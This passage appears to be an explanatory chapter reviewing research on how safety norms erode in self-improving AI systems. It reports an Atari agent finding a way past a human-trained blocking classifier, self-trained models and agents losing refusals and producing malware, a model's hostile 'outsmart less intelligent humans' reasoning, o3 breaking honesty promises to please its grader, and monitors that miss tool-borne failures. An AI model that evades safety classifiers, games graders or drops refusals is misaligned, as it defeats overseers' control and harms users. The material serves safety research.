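In URSA, DoDont, HaSD, SRSD and FoG, guidance changes the robot's reward, so the robot has to act before it can learn from the guidance. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent unacceptable acts from the first step in *Trial without Error*. A person watched a program play an Atari game in slow motion. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions permanently took over the blocking.

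The researchers themselves decided what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, the program had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas programs without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each.

Another program was penalised for catastrophic actions but was not blocked from taking them after the human phase. It never stopped causing catastrophes, even though in Pong the penalty was larger than anything it could gain, because it kept forgetting what it had learned. As training continued, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3, so it had to repeat the mistake now and then to relearn how bad it was. A robot that learned to avoid breaking vases only from penalties might similarly have to keep breaking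 one occasionally.

Human time is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such a careful program would have raised the cost to 110 days of continuous watching, because the person would have had to wait so long for each example. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose ledges are spread over many rooms, they estimated at least a year.

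A robot's curiosity, usually a worry, can help train the classifier. A robot that tries everything early gives the person watching many chances to block it, which gives the classifier many examples. Saunders and colleagues suggest using aggressive explorers for this reason. The approach works only as long as the person never misses an action that should be blocked.

The method failed in Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as the catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let the program replay that level, where it earned more points than on the next one. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier did not block this because the position looked unlike the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of a program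 with no oversight.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The new classifier cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This result covers only dangers that a person can stop at the last moment, which excludes delayed harms such as a robot leaving a door open so that the wind later knocks over a vase.

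### How the amounts compare

| Method | Source of judgement | Amount | When people give it | Unsafe acts before the robot learns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URSA | Hand-written cost | One formula and threshold | Before training | Yes |
| DoDont | Videos of good and bad behaviour | Usually 8 | Before training | Yes |
| HaSD | Comparisons of two clips | 1,400 in an hour | During training, after an unguided phase | Yes |
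| SRSD | Names for behaviours | 400 in 20 minutes | During training, after an unguided phase | Yes |
| FoG | Foundation model | Two sentences or one prompt | Before training | Yes |
| Trial without Error | Person, then a classifier | About 4.5 hours | From the first step | None in two games, some in the third |

These amounts of human input are in different units, and the smallest ones depend most on earlier human work. Sorting eight videos into good and bad takes eight yes-or-no decisions, or 8 bits, while 1,400 comparisons can provide up to 1,400 bits. DoDont needs only eight decisions because the videos already contain a solution to the task, and FoG needs only two sentences because CLIP has already learned from a vast number of captions.

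The experiments also tested only a handful of distinctions, each chosen in advance: upright or fallen, left or right, running or rolling. SRSD's 400 labels covered four target areas and took about five minutes of human time per area. At that rate, 200 distinctions for a household would take around 17 hours, which is manageable. But nobody has tested whether the time per distinction stays the same as distinctions accumulate, and FoG already had trouble with two. The estimate also assumes that someone has a list of the 200, and the vase problem was hard because the list might not include the vase.

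## Whether norms learned from people survive self-training

A pretrained language model has read about heirlooms, stairwells and prayer mats, so it might supply the 200 distinctions that nobody has written down. This solves the vase problem only if the model still acts on what it has read after many rounds of training that never involve vases.

Self-training on coding tasks involves no harmful requests, so it never rewards a model for complying with one, but it also never rewards a refusal. In Absolute Zero, refusing to attempt a task would incur the penalty for a wrong or badly formatted answer. The same network weights also produce both the model's code and its refusals, so changes that improve the code can weaken the refusals.

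### Safety scores before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested random rewards, looked for this effect in released models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they compared four Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models those models were trained from. HarmBench puts 400 harmful requests directly to a model, without trying to trick it, and HEx-PHI does the same with 300. SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests. For these three tests, the table gives the percentage of responses that an automatic judge considered safe. RedCode-Gen makes 160 requests for malicious code, and its score is the percentage that the model refused.

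| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance. A 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, for example, is 18 responses out of 400. The smallest drop on SALAD-Bench, 5.7 points, is about 1,200 responses, which is too many to be chance. But each row describes a single training run, so the figures don't show how much the drop would vary between runs.

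The most dramatic result is on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller Coder model went from 50 refusals to one. The judge counts only clear refusals, so a reply with broken or irrelevant code does not count as one. The result therefore shows that the model almost stopped refusing, but does not show that it learned to write working malware. HEx-PHI's scoring, by contrast, can understate harm. Its judge rates responses from 1 to 5, and every response below 5 counts as safe, including some that contain prohibited material.

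Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and repeated HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate fell gradually over the run. Someone who tested only after a short run would therefore see a small decline and might wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

They also tested two methods for training agents. AgentGen uses language models to write environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on solutions to them. The agent started as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, and its score on a test of safe tool use also fell. SEAgent learns to operate a computer, and a second program sets it harder tasks as it improves. Its rate of completing something unsafe rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents.

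| RiOSWorld category | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Social media | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |

The table shows five of the ten categories. They average 14 cases each, so the individual figures are rough. In one of them, the agent became safer. The phishing result is most like the vase example, because the user doesn't mention the danger and the agent has to notice it while doing something else.

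In one multimedia case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video and add a caption to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one opened an image editor and began the edit. Shao and colleagues call the request clearly unethical, though some people would call it a prank. A test that counts such cases therefore measures obedience to a particular standard as well as harm.

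SEAgent may have become less safe partly because it became more competent. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor had risen from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent, and an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more unsafe ones. Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended something unsafe, even if it failed. The rate of unsafe intent rose in most categories too, so competence is probably not the whole explanation.

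### An agent that only changed its notes

The most quoted figure from the same paper comes from an experiment in which no model was trained. It used SE-Agent, a coding agent and a different system from SEAgent. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then added this summary to the model's instructions and ran RedCode-Gen. Refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

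The model's weights did not change, so it had not lost anything it learned from people, and deleting the notes would restore the original agent. A long block of advice about solving coding problems may simply have led the model to treat a request for malware as another coding problem. Giving the model equally long notes from an unrelated source would show whether the agent's own experience mattered.

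Notes can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings, and its unsafe behaviour jumped at round 60. Regular tests of a self-improving robot can reveal slow erosion, but a single bad action that is rewarded can change the robot's habits between two tests.

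### What the decline can and cannot show

The Qwen2.5 Base and Coder models are weak examples of models with human norms, because they had not been through the usual training as assistants and their refusals came mostly from tendencies picked up in pretraining. About a third of their responses on HarmBench were unsafe even before self-training. We can therefore infer little from their loss of 4.5 to 7.8 points about a model that refuses nearly everything it should. AgentGen is better evidence because its starting model had been trained to refuse.

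Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar effect. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on entirely harmless data weakened refusals, possibly because safety training affects only the first few words of a response and is easy to overwrite. They found only harmless coding problems in the tasks and solutions from Absolute Zero's self-play, so the model had not taught itself bad behaviour by example.

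They then collected the problems that the 7B Coder model had solved correctly during self-play and, instead of using reinforcement learning, trained a fresh copy to imitate the solutions.

| 7B Coder model | Safe on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% |
| After self-play with reinforcement learning | 63.5% |
| After imitating the solutions from self-play | 52.25% |

Imitation did more than twice as much damage as reinforcement learning, which counts against blaming reinforcement learning in particular. Shao and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure may be a main cause. But both versions learned from self-generated tasks, so the comparison can't show whether it matters who wrote the tasks.

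To find that out, researchers would have to train two copies of one model with the same algorithm, checker and number of steps. One copy would set its own problems and the other would get problems written by people, of similar difficulty. If $S$ is the safety score after training, the effect of self-generated tasks is

$$\Delta=S_{\text{self-set}}-S_{\text{human-written}}$$

If the copy trained on human-written problems ended at 64 per cent on HarmBench, $\Delta$ would be −0.5, and nearly all of the 7-point loss would come from training on code in general. If it ended at 70 per cent, $\Delta$ would be −6.5, and nearly all of the loss would come from the self-set tasks. Both kinds of training would need several runs, because half a point on HarmBench is only two responses.

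Researchers could do a rougher version of this experiment with few resources by running the safety tests on Open-Reasoner-Zero and the other models that learned from human-curated problems. This would give a first estimate of $\Delta$, although the models' training algorithms differ in other ways.

### Comparing each agent with an unchanged twin

The benchmark *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) includes such a comparison in every test, but it covers only agents that rewrite their instructions, memory or tools. It argues that earlier work showed an overall loss of safety but did not establish that self-improvement caused the individual failures. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a failure that follows an update might have happened without it.

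The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to 89 files such as emails, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, it first carries out five tasks that reward efficiency or thoroughness, and may update itself as it works. The updates then stop, and five more tasks test whether its new habits cause harm in a different setting. A copy of the agent that never updates itself does the same tasks. In one case, the agent had written itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default.

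The self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. The twins' zero reflects how the tests were selected. An automatic search rewrote each task up to five times to find versions where the updated agent failed and its twin stayed safe. Das and colleagues say that such runs need not be typical.

The results for every version that the search tried are more informative.

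| Outcome on 3,435 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-updating agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged twin failed | 242 |

The self-updating agents failed 32 per cent of the time and their twins 24 per cent. In more than half of the cases where a self-updating agent failed, its twin failed too, so a researcher without twins for comparison would have blamed self-improvement for many failures it didn't cause. The 8-point gap may still overstate the effect, because the search favoured tasks on which the updated agent would do worse. The evidence that self-updating increases failures is fairly convincing, but the size of the increase in ordinary use is unknown.

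Comparing an updated agent with a twin that has had no updates also can't show which update did the damage. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this would take an agent identical to the updated one except for a single note or tool. Such an agent is easy to make by deleting one file. The same question is harder to answer for Absolute Zero, because nobody can remove a single lesson from a retrained network so neatly.

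### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero also produced an odd piece of text that people often cite as a warning. At step 132, the version trained on Llama-3.1-8B was inventing a task, and its reasoning described a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be very hard to predict, to keep "machine learning models such as Snippi" guessing. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the text ended with "This is for the brains behind the future."

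Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and say that the Llama model occasionally produced such reasoning. Yu and colleagues quote it as an example of an unsafe pattern that self-play could amplify, because nothing in the loop corrects it.

The instructions explain most of the passage. Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer for a program whose result is difficult to work out, told it that a "test subject" would attempt the task, and called the whole thing an "I.Q. test". A model that tries to outsmart its reader is following those instructions. The insult about "less intelligent humans" was not in them, but a small model trained on internet text can produce such a phrase without having any lasting aim. After the passage, the model also did nothing more harmful than write a coding puzzle.

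Such remarks might matter if they become more frequent with training. The proposer gets more reward for harder tasks, and training reinforces the reasoning together with the task it leads to, so boasts that happen to precede hard puzzles could become more common. One selected passage doesn't show how often either the original or the trained Llama model makes hostile remarks. A simple test would be to give both models the same instructions a few thousand times and count the hostile remarks from each.

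### Learning what the grader wants

Refusals can weaken as a by-product of learning to code. Training on a score can also teach a model the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

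The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the two disagree. They took a model and trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. They taught these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test and answer accordingly. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

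$$G=P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards completion})-P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. For an early version, the two probabilities were 40 and 24 per cent, so $G$ was 16 points. For a late version, they were 87 and 9 per cent, so $G$ was 78 points. The late model plainly recognised the norm, because it often spelled out the choice in its reasoning before breaking the promise.

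The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over trivial matters such as quotation mark style. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers that did not involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

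Learning to reward-hack made the open model gpt-oss-120b more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs shifted its behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also cite a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which training on open reward hacking increased misconduct on prompts unlike those used in training, so cheating learned on coding tests can spread to situations unrelated to code. They interpret this as a sign that the model had come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

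### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Doing whatever the grader rewards works on almost every kind of task, whereas most learned habits work on only one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 20 rewarded rounds, and each doubles the weight of the strategies that earned the reward. If all 20 use the same kind of task, the general strategy and a habit specific to that task both double 20 times, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each specific habit doubles only twice, to 4 times its original weight. The general strategy still doubles 20 times, growing about a million-fold, so it would overtake the habits even if it started out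 100,000 times rarer.

In the post's model, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so greater diversity can make up for a strategy being rarer at the start. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) use a more general framework to make a similar prediction, that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

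What a model brings into training should matter too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training pushes a behaviour $a$ up or down at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how often the model does it, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. With the same reward, a behaviour that the model shows half the time gets 50 times the push of one it shows 1 per cent of the time. This is some comfort for those who rely on good pretraining, since common good habits grow fastest. But the formula applies only to behaviours that the training tasks bring out. Self-set coding puzzles never call for a refusal or for care with a vase, so even a very common norm gets no push from them.

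### Which of these findings apply to self-set tasks

The o3 and Anthropic results concern reinforcement learning in general. Højmark and colleagues did not study self-play either, but their result depends on a model learning about a grader, regardless of who sets the tasks. Absolute Zero also has a grader, the code executor, so the same mechanism could operate there. But its training is much narrower, with three types of coding task and a single grader. If the diversity hypothesis is right, this narrowness should make reward-seeking less likely than in a long training run over many kinds of work.

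SPADE, in which a model writes whole environments along with their scoring code, would be a more worrying case. It is meant to make training more varied, but it also gives the model constant practice at thinking about what a scoring program will accept. The proposer in Absolute Zero also reads a list of evaluation criteria each time it invents a task. Its designers want it to pay attention to them, so a model that mentions the criteria in its reasoning isn't necessarily misaligned. The test developed by Højmark and colleagues could distinguish this intended attention from misalignment, if someone ran it on a self-play model before and after training.

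Reward hacking can spread only if the training signal can be exploited. An executor that compares outputs has few loopholes, while a judge that grows more lenient, as in Soft-SVeRL, has many. *CompassPlay*'s proposer exploited a loophole by renaming old theorems. It is an open question whether a model that learns such a trick on tasks it made itself becomes less honest elsewhere, as Anthropic's model did.

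### Repairing the damage

The most direct remedy is to train for safety again after self-training. Shao and colleagues took the 7B Base version of Absolute Zero and trained it on 1,000 pairs of responses from a human-preference dataset, raising the probability of the safer response in each pair. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64.0 before self-training. The remaining gap is only five responses out of 400, though they describe the result as falling short of full recovery. A bigger limitation is that this model had lost the least on HarmBench during self-training, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 pairs could restore a Coder model that had gone from 50 refusals to one.

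For agents whose weights had not changed, the researchers tried adding a sentence to the instructions. SE-Agent's new instructions described its notes as references and told it to decide for itself. The researchers tried something similar on AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to combine several calls to a model. AFlow's search had produced a workflow that generated three answers and picked one, and the picking step tended to select more detailed answers, including more detailed malware.

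| Remedy | Score before self-improvement | After | With the remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training (Absolute Zero, HarmBench) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72% |
| "For reference only" note (SE-Agent, RedCode-Gen) | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
| Safety reminder when picking (AFlow, RedCode-Gen) | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

The note to SE-Agent did not reduce its skill, since the agent still solved 60 per cent of 50 software problems. The reminder to AFlow was possible only because people had looked at the finished system and found the faulty step.

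Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and intercept its mistakes. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read an agent's reasoning and had a second language model check whatever the monitor flagged. This system stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures that came from altered instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools. When an agent calls a tool that leaks private data, its reasoning can look harmless because the fault is inside the tool.

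Mixing safety data into self-training would address the cause earlier. Designers could, for example, add requests to Absolute Zero that the model is rewarded for declining. A code executor couldn't grade those, so a human or model would again have to judge them. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this. Yu and colleagues propose a related measure, penalizing only the unsafe steps in a model's reasoning, but they have no results for it either. SIGMA's training on moral dilemmas suggests that a model can learn norms from material it wrote itself, though nobody has alternated that training with long periods of self-play to see which effect is stronger.

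For reward hacking, researchers have tried "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the cheat is allowed. This should make the model less likely to learn to deceive people to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that the method helps partially and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

They raise a harder problem for every remedy that works through reward. If a model has learned to please graders, safety training may change only its beliefs about what graders want in certain settings. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A robot that had learned to please graders might avoid the vase only in rooms that resembled a safety test.
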